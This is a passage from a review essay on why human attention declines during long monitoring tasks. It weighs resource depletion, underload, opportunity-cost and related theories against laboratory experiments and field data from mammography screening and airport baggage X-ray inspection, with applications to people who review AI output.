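It is also unclear whether blood flow measures the mental resources an observer has left or only those in use. Warm and colleagues explain that active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the vessels and brings in more blood. Blood flow should therefore slow in an observer who has stopped trying, just as it would in one who is exhausted. The control group rules out time alone as the cause, but it can't rule out a loss of interest, because people in that group had no task and so no effort to withdraw.

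Pupil measurements have the same limitation. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, had 28 students watch four rotating patterns for 30 minutes and press a key when one fell out of step. A second experiment with 25 people measured reaction times. In both, the pupil's response to task events shrank as performance declined. Pupil size before the events, which researchers often use as an index of general arousal, had no consistent relation to performance, which counts against the old idea that observers simply become sleepy. The shrinking response suggests that targets stirred people less over time, but that would be expected under any of the accounts.

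Guidetti and colleagues identify the missing resource as glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the cells that support neurons. In their account, heavy mental work uses up this store when the blood cannot deliver fuel fast enough. Hemmerich and colleagues note reports that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention, although a glycogen reserve might cover the shortage. They conclude that researchers still have to show whether glucose or glycogen plays a causal role. Without that evidence, the term "resource" is largely a label for whatever declines.

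### Resource control: the capacity stays, the control weakens

In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to combine the two views in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They proposed that a person's total capacity stays the same throughout a watch and is divided between the task and the person's own thoughts. Capacity tends to go to those thoughts by default, and keeping it on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct attention deliberately. This control weakens with time on task, so a growing share of capacity goes to mind-wandering. Performance suffers only when the task gets less capacity than it needs.

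Suppose, for example, that a reviewer has 100 units of capacity and needs 60 to check an output properly. At the start, the reviewer keeps 90 units on the task. After twenty minutes this has fallen to 75, so the reviewer is daydreaming more but still checking properly. By forty minutes it is down to 55, and the reviewer starts to miss faults. If each output needed 80 units, the misses would start within the first twenty minutes, even though attention drifted at the same rate.

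This account explains both why people find the work effortful and why their minds wander more as it goes on. Neither depletion nor underload alone explains both. It also predicts that executive control should decline along with detection, which Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) found in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*. The support is modest, however. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as significant but relatively small, and cite another study that found no loss of executive control over time.

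The account's weak point is that it doesn't clearly explain why control weakens. Hemmerich and colleagues take the theory to mean that observers adopt less effortful ways of working as they learn how rare targets are. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, take it to mean that executive control runs out. Their interpretation makes it a depletion theory, with a narrower resource that is just as hard to measure.

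### Effort that no longer seems worth it

The opportunity-cost account, which Kurzban and colleagues put forward in 2013, does not rely on exhaustion. A person can use executive control for only a few things at once, so using it on one task means giving up others. The brain keeps comparing the value of the present task with that of the alternatives, usually unconsciously. When the alternatives begin to seem more valuable, the task feels effortful and the person starts to withdraw from it. *When do we experience effort?*, a paper that rejects accounts of this kind, quotes Kurzban and colleagues as calling effort "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing.

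On this view, tiredness signals that one's time could be better spent, much as hunger can prompt eating before the body has run out of fuel. This avoids the problem with the underload account, because a boring task should feel tiring when it offers little. It also predicts that if the task becomes valuable enough, performance should recover at once, without any rest, and stay high for as long as the task stays valuable. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. This could mean that people had little capacity left, or that the reward soon lost its appeal.

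The students in Grier's study handed in their watches and phones, and those in Gartenberg's gave up their phones, yet their performance still declined. An opportunity-cost theorist would answer that the alternatives need not be in the room, since the students could always think about something more interesting. That may be true, but it makes the account hard to refute. Unless researchers measure the value of the alternatives separately, they can explain any decline by saying that something else must have seemed more worthwhile.

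One proposal combines stored energy with this weighing of effort against benefits. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, its proponents suggest that the brain has reserves for short bursts of extra work but draws on them only when the task seems worth it. An observer could then be both low on energy and unwilling to use what remains.

Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation theory (2020) started from the puzzle that people respond more slowly as they miss more targets in most laboratory tasks, but faster in tasks such as industrial inspection. In three experiments, Rubinstein found that this difference depended mainly on how people had to respond when a target was present and when it was absent. It did not depend on whether they had to search the display, or on whether they or the computer set the pace.

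Rubinstein concluded that people use various tactics to disengage from unrewarding work. Someone who responds only to targets can save effort by paying less attention, and then reacts slowly when one appears. Someone who must answer yes or no to every item can also save effort by answering "no" sooner. Reviewers of AI output must approve or report each item, so if Rubinstein is right, a decline would show up as faster approvals and more missed faults. Faster approvals alone would not be enough evidence, since practice also makes people faster. If reviewers who were free to hurry slowed down as they missed more faults, that would be harder to explain with this theory.

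### Experiments that change the demand

Making a task more demanding could help distinguish exhaustion (depletion) from boredom (underload), because depletion predicts a steeper decline and underload usually predicts a shallower one. Guidetti and colleagues instead say that underload predicts an unchanged or larger decline, although they expect a more engaging task to reduce it. This may be a slip, but demand and engagement are easy to confuse, and few experiments have changed one without the other.

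Gartenberg and colleagues compared a task that required memory with one that did not. Sixty students, 30 on each task, spent 40 minutes looking for rare combinations of coloured letters. Earlier experiments had usually displayed the items equally long in both kinds of task, which may have put the memory group at a disadvantage because remembering takes longer. The researchers therefore adjusted the viewing time for each student until all could do the task about equally well. The average was 556 milliseconds with memory and 522 without. Accuracy then declined by similar amounts in the two groups. The memory task produced a steeper decline only when the researchers counted slow responses as errors.

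This undermines some of the older evidence for depletion, since other studies had routinely applied such deadlines. Recordings of eye movements showed that as the watch went on, students took longer to move from the first letter to the second, and longer still to respond after seeing both. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute the delays to microlapses, interruptions of perhaps a few hundredths of a second that accumulate within a single judgement, and these may explain the decline instead. Microlapses mostly slow responses when there is no deadline, but lead to missed targets when there is one.

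Other researchers have added tasks rather than memory demands. Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, showed everyone the same mixture of arrows and occasional countdowns. People in the single-task condition responded only when the middle arrow was clearly out of line. In the dual task they also had to stop the countdowns. In the triple task they did both and also reported which way the middle arrow pointed whenever it was not clearly out of line. An earlier study by Luna and colleagues had found a decline in the single and triple tasks but not in the dual one, so it seemed that a moderate load might protect people from both boredom and exhaustion.

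The new study did not support this. Its 120 participants declined in both the single and the dual task. The decline was steepest in the triple task, for which the researchers used data from another 120 people in two earlier studies. This favours depletion over underload, since the people with the least to do should have been the most bored. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the triple task or the easier ones, and about half of the participants in every condition received mild electrical brain stimulation. The triple task also differed in kind, because it required people to suppress a frequent response in order to give the rare one, whereas people in the single task had no other response to suppress.

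Rann and Almor (2025) tried to test three accounts at once in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In two experiments, 123 people steered in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while also responding to targets, some in quick succession and some after longer gaps. The depletion account predicted a decline mainly when targets came quickly, and the underload account predicted one mainly when they came slowly. The opportunity cost account predicted that people would get worse at one task while improving at the other, as they moved their effort to where it seemed most useful.

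The timing of the decline varied between measures, and varied more when targets came quickly. Rann and Almor conclude that all three accounts are partly right. That may be true, but the design made this conclusion likely. The study used several measures from two tasks and assigned a different account to each pattern, so a mixed result would support every account to some extent and refute none.

In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) had 30 young adults judge pairs of lines in two sessions on different days. In one session they compared the lines with each other, and in the other they compared them with a length held in memory. The researchers had used pilot tests to match the visual difficulty of the two tasks. People made more false alarms in the task without memory, although the researchers had expected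 the memory task to produce more false alarms and a larger increase over time. Overall accuracy fell from 91 percent in the first quarter to 89 percent afterwards, with no significant difference between the tasks.

Curley and colleagues suggest that keeping a length in mind prepared people for the next pair and so prevented hasty responses. Their explanation combines fatigue with motivation. As performance slips, a person either tries harder or accepts a lower standard and takes tiny rests. The study is small, and a drop of two percentage points leaves little room for differences between conditions. Even so, it is another study in which memory load did not have the effect that depletion predicts. Depletion also predicts that the fast, demanding task in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* would wear down people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, but it did not.

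Helton and Russell had 266 students watch for small ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of the screen. Partway through, some students rested for about 106 seconds while a countdown showed the time left. Others searched for letters instead, and the rest carried on with the ovals. Everyone then did a final block with the ovals.

| During the interruption | Slowing of responses afterwards | Change in measured sensitivity (A′) |
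|---|---|---|
| Rest | 18 ms | +0.016 |
| Letter task | 33 ms | −0.024 |
| Same task | 70 ms | −0.025 |

If monotony had caused the decline, switching to letters should have helped a good deal. The switch roughly halved the slowing in responses, but measured sensitivity (A′) fell as much as it did among participants who worked without stopping. Because A′ can fall when only the response criterion has changed, response times are the safer evidence, and they were also best with rest. In a second experiment with 521 students, those who rested again performed best and those who continued performed worst.

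Depletion explains these results well, but opportunity cost could explain much of the same pattern, since a person at rest is free to think about anything, while a person searching for letters has only switched from one dull task to another. The first experiment also lasted less than five minutes, and a decline that appears so quickly may not have the same cause as one that develops over half an hour.

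The simple versions of both older accounts fit these experiments worst, because extra demand does not reliably make the decline steeper and extra activity does not reliably prevent it. The resource-control and opportunity-cost accounts fit better, though partly because they make fewer firm predictions.

### What each account predicts for a reviewer

None of these experiments had participants read and judge text, so the predictions below extend the theories to review work. The entries for resource control and opportunity cost are the least certain.

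| Account | Harder items | More variety | Higher stakes | A rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Steeper decline | Little help, unless the new items use a different capacity | A better start, then a steeper decline | Recovery, most of all if the reviewer does nothing demanding |
| Underload | Shallower decline if the difficulty is engaging | Shallower decline | Shallower decline while the stakes hold attention | Recovery, but a change of task should work too |
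| Resource control | Misses begin sooner, unless interest keeps attention on the task | Shallower decline if it reduces mind-wandering | Shallower decline if motivation strengthens control | Recovery if control returns |
| Opportunity cost | Earlier withdrawal, unless the items are also more rewarding | Shallower decline if the new items are more interesting | Shallower decline for as long as the stakes matter to the reviewer | Recovery if the break satisfies the wish to do something else |
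| Dynamic allocation | More skimming, since a shortcut saves more effort | Little change, unless the work pays better | Less skimming | Little lasting effect if the payoff stays low |

The effect of harder items depends largely on what makes them hard. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people declined more when targets were harder to see, but also one in which people performed better when the targets varied more in appearance. A subtle fault in a long, repetitive answer may resemble a target that is hard to see, while a queue of different problems that each need some thought may be more like a set of varied targets. Making review more challenging could therefore worsen the decline or improve performance.

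The evidence that variety helps is limited. Performance declined in Head and Helton's experiment even though the pictures changed, and switching to letters gave Helton and Russell's students only partial relief. On the depletion account, a reviewer who moves from checking summaries to checking customer replies should recover very little, because both tasks involve reading and comparing text. On the underload account, the move should help, at least until the replies become as familiar as the summaries.

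Raising the stakes is a better test, because the effect over time should differ between saving effort and exhaustion. Suppose reviewers earn a large bonus for every fault they find in the second hour. If they have been saving effort, they should do better throughout that hour. If they have exhausted some capacity, they should improve briefly and then fall back, perhaps below reviewers without the bonus. The short burst of improvement in the reward studies looks more like exhaustion, but laboratory rewards are small. Hancock has argued that the decline arises because someone else imposes the watch. If so, a bonus might matter less than letting reviewers choose when and how to work.

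Every account except perhaps dynamic allocation predicts some recovery after a rest, so finding that breaks help can't decide between them, but comparing what people do during the break might. Suppose some reviewers spend ten minutes reading their own messages while others sit quietly. The depletion account predicts that the quiet group will perform better afterwards, because reading messages uses much the same capacity as reading AI output. The opportunity cost account predicts that the message readers may do better, because they have done what they had wanted to do for the past hour.

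## Do professionals decline in real inspection work?

Professional inspectors do seem to miss slightly more targets as a session goes on, but the loss is much smaller than in most laboratory tasks, and in some studies it can't be distinguished from no loss. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical index but only four from real work. One was a wartime Royal Air Force report, in which radar operators' performance declined after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another was the NORAD experiment, which found no overall effect of time on task. The other two covered Norwegian mammograms and airport baggage. The count omits at least one other airport study, which did find a decline.

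Results from industrial inspection are mixed. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, cite one study in which people looking for noxious weeds from the air got significantly worse over several hours, and another in which inspectors showed no change during a four-hour, self-paced test with electrical probes. They also cite a 1985 review, which observed that inspectors on a long shift often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them. This may explain some of the disagreement, because a shift of several hours may contain very little sustained watching.

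### A million women's mammograms

Breast screening is a good setting in which to look for a decline, because readers examine long runs of mammograms, nearly all of them normal, and many missed cancers come to light later. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues used a year of records, starting in 2012, from 46 screening centres in England. The records covered 1,069,566 women and 360 qualified readers, each of whom had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, or 0.82 percent. Another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within the next three years.

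Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many women a reader had assessed since the last break. They defined a break as at least 20 minutes without a decision and followed readers up to the 200th woman. They analysed only the first reader's decisions, because at most centres the second reader could see what the first had decided.

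Readers recommended recall for 4.66 percent of women at the start of a session, 3.99 percent by the 40th woman, 3.69 percent by the 100th and 3.24 percent by the 200th. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so the drop was mainly in false alarms. Readers also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1. Neither the number of cancers they detected nor their sensitivity changed significantly. In medicine, sensitivity means the share of cancers detected (the hit rate), not d′.

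Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between the first and last of these recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. The number of women spared further tests would probably be smaller, because when the two readers disagree about a woman's case, arbitration decides whether to recall her.

The finding of "no significant change" in cancer detection could hide a modest decline. For every five women assessed since the last break, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95 percent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, or 40 such steps, this compounds to about 0.92. The best estimate is that readers were detecting about 8 percent fewer cancers by the 200th woman than at the start, with an interval from 21 percent fewer to 3 percent more. This assumes, as the researchers' model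 did, that any change was steady over the session.

The study is much more informative about the first half hour. At the median pace of 36 seconds per woman, a reader assesses about 60 women in 36 minutes. At the pessimistic end of the interval, detection falls by only 7 percent in that time, so a reader who started out catching 80 percent of cancers would then catch about 74 percent. Teichner's laboratory average was a fall of about 10 percentage points over the same period. The English readers may have declined a little, but almost certainly more slowly than the typical laboratory observer.

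### Why the two readers worked in opposite orders

The records came from a randomised trial designed to reduce the harm from a vigilance decrement. Its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If readers get worse towards the end, both will be at their worst for the same women. In the trial, the second reader went through some batches in reverse, so that mammograms the first reader saw late came early for the second.

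Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers detected, but this is limited evidence against a decline. The median batch held 35 women, so at the protocol's average pace of two women a minute, many batches would have taken less than 20 minutes. Some readers went straight on to another batch, but the trial reversed the order only within batches.

The reversal was more useful for checking whether the fall in recall came from the readers or from the women. If clinics tended to put women with suspicious signs near the top of each batch, recall would fall through the batch even if readers never changed, but it would rise for a reader who started from the bottom. In the trial, recall fell and reading became faster in both directions, with more than half a million women in each, so the order of the women can't explain the pattern. The check is limited to single batches of at most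 111 women, and the published curves stop at the 60th, so it provides little evidence about the second hour of a long session.

Differences between readers could also have misled the researchers. If quick readers who seldom recall anyone also prefer long sessions, they will make a larger share of the late decisions, and recall will appear to fall even if no individual reader changes. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given length, so that the early and late cases came from the same sessions. Recall and reading time still fell. They had also excluded cases that readers moved out of order, since a reader may put a difficult case aside for later, but including those cases did not change the conclusions.

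### What a break did to recall

After at least eight hours away, when they usually returned the next morning, readers recalled about 5 percent of women at first and about 3.5 percent by the 200th. When the researchers counted every break of 20 minutes or more, recall started at 4.7 percent and ended at 3.2 percent. This second group includes the overnight breaks, so the short breaks alone must have raised recall by less than the figures suggest. In a separate analysis by length of break, readers were likewise more reluctant to recall women after less than an hour away than after more than 12 hours.

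Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly passes, followed the same pattern. It was 95.3 percent for the first 30 cases of the day, 95.7 percent for the first 30 after any break of at least 20 minutes, and 96.5 percent by the second hundred cases of the day. A break made readers slower and more willing to recall women, though a short break did so only partly.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that the criterion becomes stricter only because people are learning how rare targets are. Someone who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year already knows that cancer is rare, yet these readers began every day more willing to recall women and became less willing as the day went on. Perhaps a long run of normal mammograms makes readers less likely to expect cancer in the next one, and time away lets that expectation recover. Fatigue or a wish to save effort could produce the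 same pattern.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening services let readers work long uninterrupted sessions if they want to. That makes sense if readers raise fewer false alarms later in a session without missing more cancers. If they also detect 8 percent fewer cancers by the end, the choice is much less clear, because a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary test.

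### A small loss in Norway

The Norwegian screening programme showed a similar pattern, this time with a statistically significant fall in cancers detected. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. They defined a batch as consecutive readings less than 15 minutes apart. The table compares their adjusted estimates with the English figures. Its first column gives the figures for the start of the session in England and the 10th case in Norway.

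| | Near the start | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: women recommended for recall | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| England: average reading time | 73.7 s | 60.6 s | 55.1 s |
| Norway: false positives | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Norway: cancers detected per 1,000 readings | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Norway: share of cancers detected | 88.6% | 86.9% | 84.8% |

At the 200th case, Norwegian radiologists raised about 15 fewer false alarms and detected 0.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 readings than at the 10th. They avoided nearly 40 false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. The change looks more serious when measured as the probability of missing a cancer, which rose by a third, from 11.4 to 15.2 percent.

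The 10 percent fall in cancers detected is close to the 8 percent fall that the English odds ratio implies. The main difference between the two studies is that only one estimate reached statistical significance, though they are often contrasted as showing a decline and no decline.

Part of the Norwegian decline may come from the order in which cases were read. The radiologists detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch, nearly twice the rate after the 66th. In batches of a single case, the rate was 47.7 per 1,000. Backmann and colleagues explain that when there is a backlog, radiographers or the first reader may tell a radiologist about a suspicious case, and the radiologist then reads it straight away. They left the first three cases out of the adjusted analysis, but some of the flagged cases may have come fourth or fifth. If the obvious cancers tend to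 come early, the later ones will be harder to detect, and the share detected will fall even if the radiologist stays just as alert. The Norwegian study had no batches read in reverse order to test this.

The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. This left out cancers that both radiologists missed, so the true miss probability was higher throughout, and it is hard to say whether the increase over a batch was larger or smaller than the estimate. The English researchers did include cancers that appeared within three years. Some of those cancers would have been invisible at screening to any reader, fresh or tired, so including them makes any real change in performance harder to see.

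### Looking for less time and reporting less

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain both countries' results with the multiple-decision model, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed to explain why people miss rare targets. In this model, a search has three stages:

1. The reader takes in the whole image at a glance. Experts can sometimes tell that something is wrong within a quarter of a second, and this first impression guides where they look.
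2. The reader picks out one area and decides whether it looks enough like a cancer to report. This is the familiar criterion, applied to each area in turn.
3. If the area looks normal, the reader moves on to another. This continues until the search reaches a "quitting threshold", and the reader then passes the image.

A reader can therefore miss a cancer by dismissing it or by stopping the search before reaching it. The researchers propose that, over a session, the criterion becomes stricter and the quitting threshold falls, while the ability to tell cancer from normal tissue (d′) stays the same. This would explain why readers become faster and recall fewer women, and it fits the English estimates of d′ and the criterion.

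However, the model does predict that readers will miss some additional cancers. If a reader catches 80 percent of cancers with a specificity of 95.7 percent, and a stricter criterion alone raises specificity to 96.5 percent, the standard formulas from signal detection theory put the new hit rate at about 77 percent. Stopping the search earlier could lower it further. A loss of three percentage points is well within what the English data allow, so the model is compatible with a small decline in detection. The researchers describe the pattern as a shift in threshold and not a vigilance decrement, which makes the disagreement with the laboratory studies look larger than it is. The laboratory studies that separated criterion, sensitivity and lapses also found a stricter criterion, and for anyone who needs a cancer detected, the extra misses are a decrement whatever their cause.

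The loss reached significance only in Norway. The English team suggests this is because English readers recall women so readily that a slightly stricter criterion removes only images with minimal signs of cancer. But I'd expect such readers to raise more false alarms than the Norwegians, and they raised fewer.

At the start of a session, English readers recommended recall for 4.66 percent of all women, while Norwegian radiologists' false positives alone came to 5.4 percent. The comparison is imperfect because a Norwegian flag only sends the case to a meeting that decides on recall. Reading speed may be a better explanation. Norwegian radiologists took a median of 35 seconds at the 10th case and 23 seconds at the 150th, whereas the English median for all cases was 36 seconds. But Backmann's team estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17 percent of the fall in cancers detected.

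### Baggage screeners under load

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which bags to search by hand. Real bombs and guns rarely appear, so many airports use software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The airports can then measure how often screeners catch a threat.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, used such records from one airport, with sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the study found no overall effect of time on task, and that the hit rate held steady when the event rate was low. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled. *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from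 the Swiss security research group CASRA, gives a slightly different timing, with the decline starting at ten minutes.

The researchers divided sessions into low and high workload at 5.4 images a minute only because it was the median, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). They had no record of false alarms, so they couldn't distinguish lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

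Buser and her colleagues then ran a field experiment with longer sessions. They randomly divided the screeners at one checkpoint into two groups and followed them for 18 weeks. Screeners in the first group could work for up to 60 minutes but were told to stop if they felt tired or unable to concentrate. The second group kept to the usual 20 minutes. The final analysis included 22 screeners from the first group and 19 from the second, all of whom worked in a quiet room away from the passengers. Sessions averaged 34.7 minutes in the first group and 20.8 in the second, and the groups caught almost the same share of seeded threats, 85.5 and 85.7 percent.

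Within the longer sessions, hits fell significantly only under high load, which CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023) gives as 12.0 images a minute, compared with 8.7 for the average load. At every load level, screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as time went on. The pattern resembles the one in mammography, and Buser and colleagues take it as support for Rubinstein's idea that people speed up to save effort.

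The average load in this study was well above the rate Meuter and Lacherez counted as high, yet hits did not fall significantly. So there is no single number of images per minute at which screeners start to decline. Both studies also measured load by the number of images a screener had got through, which depends partly on how fast the screener works. Some of the misses at "high load" may therefore have come from rushing rather than from a busy checkpoint.

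At average load, across 6,332 seeded images, the estimated odds of a hit fell by about 7 percent for each standard deviation increase in time on task, with an interval from a 14 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. As in England, the study did not find a clear decline but could easily have missed a modest one.

A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), did find a decline. It analysed 642,035 seeded images that 1,482 screeners at a European airport had judged over two years. The screeners worked both at the noisy checkpoint and in a remote room, usually for about 20 minutes at a time. Their hit rate fell with time on task in both places, and faster under high load, but the loss was tiny. Each standard deviation of time on task lowered the odds of a hit by 2.6 percent, which is about 0.3 of a percentage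 point for a screener who catches 87 percent of threats.

Screeners caught 1.14 percentage points more of the threats in the remote room, but their hit rate fell about as fast there as at the checkpoint. Quiet and having no queue seem to help from the start rather than slow the decline. In both this study and Buser's, differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time on task.

The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent. One of them, Adrian Schwaninger, also chairs CASRA, which supplies software to airport security companies, and many airports would like longer sessions. Both papers still report declines, so there is no sign that this influenced the results, but it would be good for another group to repeat the work.

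### Why the loss is smaller than in the laboratory

The most convincing explanation is that the target stays in view. Speed and colleagues point out that in every study in See's 1995 meta-analysis, the item was visible for 1.5 seconds or less. A mammogram or a scanned bag stays on the screen until the reader decides or a generous time limit runs out. The decline among wartime radar operators supports this explanation, because they were professionals doing real work but their targets were faint and brief.

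Control over the pace probably helps too. Hits at airports fell most under high load, when screeners had the least time to spare, but this evidence is suggestive at best because load partly reflects the screener's own speed. Any benefit does not come from letting tired people slow down, since readers in England and Norway sped up, as did Buser's screeners.

Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues think motivation is part of the explanation, because a screening radiologist knows that someone may die if they miss a target, which isn't true in an experiment. There is some evidence that the test setting matters, since even trained radiologists have declined under test conditions. Backmann and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which radiologists read specially assembled sets of images. The share of abnormalities they detected fell over sets of 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays and 100 chest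 scans, but not over sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. However, the sets without a decline were the shortest, so the length of the session may matter as much as the setting. Motivation can't be the whole explanation, since the crews hunting submarines had very strong reasons to concentrate and still declined.

Seeded threats may help airport screeners stay alert, because they make targets less rare and screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that this feedback may improve both motivation and detection, which would fit Norman Mackworth's finding that feedback could remove the decline. However, the English mammography readers had no seeded cancers and might wait years to learn of a miss, and their decline was also small, so seeding can't be necessary for good performance late in a session. Seeding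 also complicates the measurement. Buser cites a finding that about a third of the seeded images look unrealistic, so screeners may catch some of them by spotting the fake, and that skill may hold up better over time than finding a real weapon.

The freedom to stop is the hardest explanation to test with these data. Mammography readers chose when to take a break, and Buser's screeners were told to stop when their concentration failed. Cases late in a long session therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of the same length, as the English researchers did, does not solve this problem, because everyone who reached the 150th woman had chosen to go on.

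In Buser's study, screeners recorded ending 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions for reasons of their own, but they gave no reason for stopping in most of the others. Fifteen of them answered a survey at the end and said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average. If people can tell when they are about to decline, letting them stop protects against it, and the results should carry over to other workplaces that allow it. The results are a poor guide to what would happen if an employer made everyone work the full hour.

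## Do breaks restore detection?

In several laboratory tasks, a rest improved detection after it had fallen. The best experiment with professional baggage screeners found no benefit from breaks, but the screeners' detection was not declining, so there was no loss for breaks to reverse.

The answer also depends on the kind of break. Break schedules differ in how long people work before stopping, how long they stop, what they do during the break, and who decides when they stop. Experiments often change several of these at once, so it is risky to apply a result from one kind of break to another. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) also sorts breaks into types in its review of the evidence.

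### Early experiments

Norman Mackworth tested both a rest and an interruption. According to Shalev, some of Mackworth's observers did the clock test in two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and their detection recovered fully. But someone who followed this schedule all day would spend half of it resting.

Other observers watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Having to wait for the call lowered their detection overall. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and detection then rose sharply. These observers had not rested, so they must have been capable of better detection than they showed just before the call. The call broke up the watch, put the observer in touch with another person and asked for more effort, so it is hard to say which of these helped.

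*The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect, which seems to contradict this. That report may refer to another of Mackworth's conditions, in which observers also watched a second display showing an aircraft. Mackworth told them that the aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should be especially alert then. Shalev reports that this made no difference. Perhaps a request for effort works only when it interrupts the watch, but the two conditions differed in too many ways to show that.

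Much shorter interruptions also helped in an experiment by Jenkins (1958). People watched a clock like Mackworth's for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the light more slowly as time went on. A group with a 30-second interruption every five minutes showed much smaller changes in both, although the interruptions took up only about a tenth of the session. Jenkins also noticed that when people responded quickly to the light, they detected the most double steps and made the fewest false reports. This suggests that the more alert observers were better at telling signals from non-signals, and weren't just reporting more.

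In an experiment the same year, McCormack interrupted a watch after 40 minutes and found that response times improved more after longer breaks. The experiment did not count missed targets, so it can't show that longer breaks prevent more misses.

Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, ran a more direct test of rest for the US Army. Forty National Guard trainees watched a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, four a second, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light, which happened 24 times an hour. Half of the trainees worked continuously for 90 minutes. The others left their booths for 10 minutes after 30 and 60 minutes of work. The trainees who rested kept up a high, almost constant detection rate, while the rate of those who worked continuously dropped markedly and stayed low. The result was similar when only six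 lamps an hour failed.

This is good evidence that a 10-minute rest can prevent a loss from building up over an hour and a half. It is less informative about changes within each half hour, because Bergum and Lehr averaged detection over 30-minute blocks. The rested trainees could have declined during every block and recovered during every break. Bergum and Lehr also measured correct detections and response times but not false alarms, so their results don't rule out that rest made the trainees more willing to press the button, much as English mammography readers recalled more women after time away.

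The three most effective measures in Bergum and Lehr's 14 experiments were rest, supervision by an officer, and letting two people watch together and talk about the signals. Pairs do better partly because two people have two chances to notice the same signal. Supervision gives the observer no rest, so its success suggests, like Mackworth's telephone call, that people who are missing signals could often detect more of them. Bergum and Lehr thought their results strongly supported an explanation based on motivation.

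### Can a moment's change of task be enough?

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that observers need only a moment away from the task, not rest. They argued that people gradually lose hold of the goal of a long task, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and called this goal habituation. Briefly dropping the goal and then taking it up again reactivates it and should prevent the decline.

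They tested the idea on 84 people who did a repetitive visual task for 50 minutes. The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes the four groups:

- The control group did only the main task.
- The "switch" group memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if one appeared on the screen. Digits appeared twice.
- The "no-switch" group memorised digits and had the same instructions, but no digits appeared.
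- The "digit-ignored" group saw the same digits as the switch group but had instructions to ignore them.

Performance fell in every group except the switch group. To avoid the decline, people had to turn to the digits and then back to the main task. The comparison groups show that remembering the digits or seeing them was not enough.

The effect is surprisingly large for two diversions in 50 minutes, though, and each group had only about 21 people. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested the idea on 498 people and found no benefit. Some briefly switched tasks during the watch, and others received cues unrelated to its content. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed about as much in these groups as in the comparison groups, and the groups reported similar workloads and amounts of off-task thought. The statistical analysis gave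 substantial evidence that the switches had no effect, rather than merely failing to detect one.

Helton and Russell support resource depletion, which predicts this result, so they were not neutral. But their sample was about six times as large, which makes theirs the safer finding. An organisation should not rely on an occasional pop-up question to keep reviewers alert.

### Rest compared with other work

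A longer change of task may do more to restore detection. In the second of their 2015 experiments, Helton and Russell had 521 students watch for misplaced ovals for about three and a half minutes, then spend 1.8 minutes on one of five activities before returning to the ovals. The table compares the block after the interruption with the block just before it.

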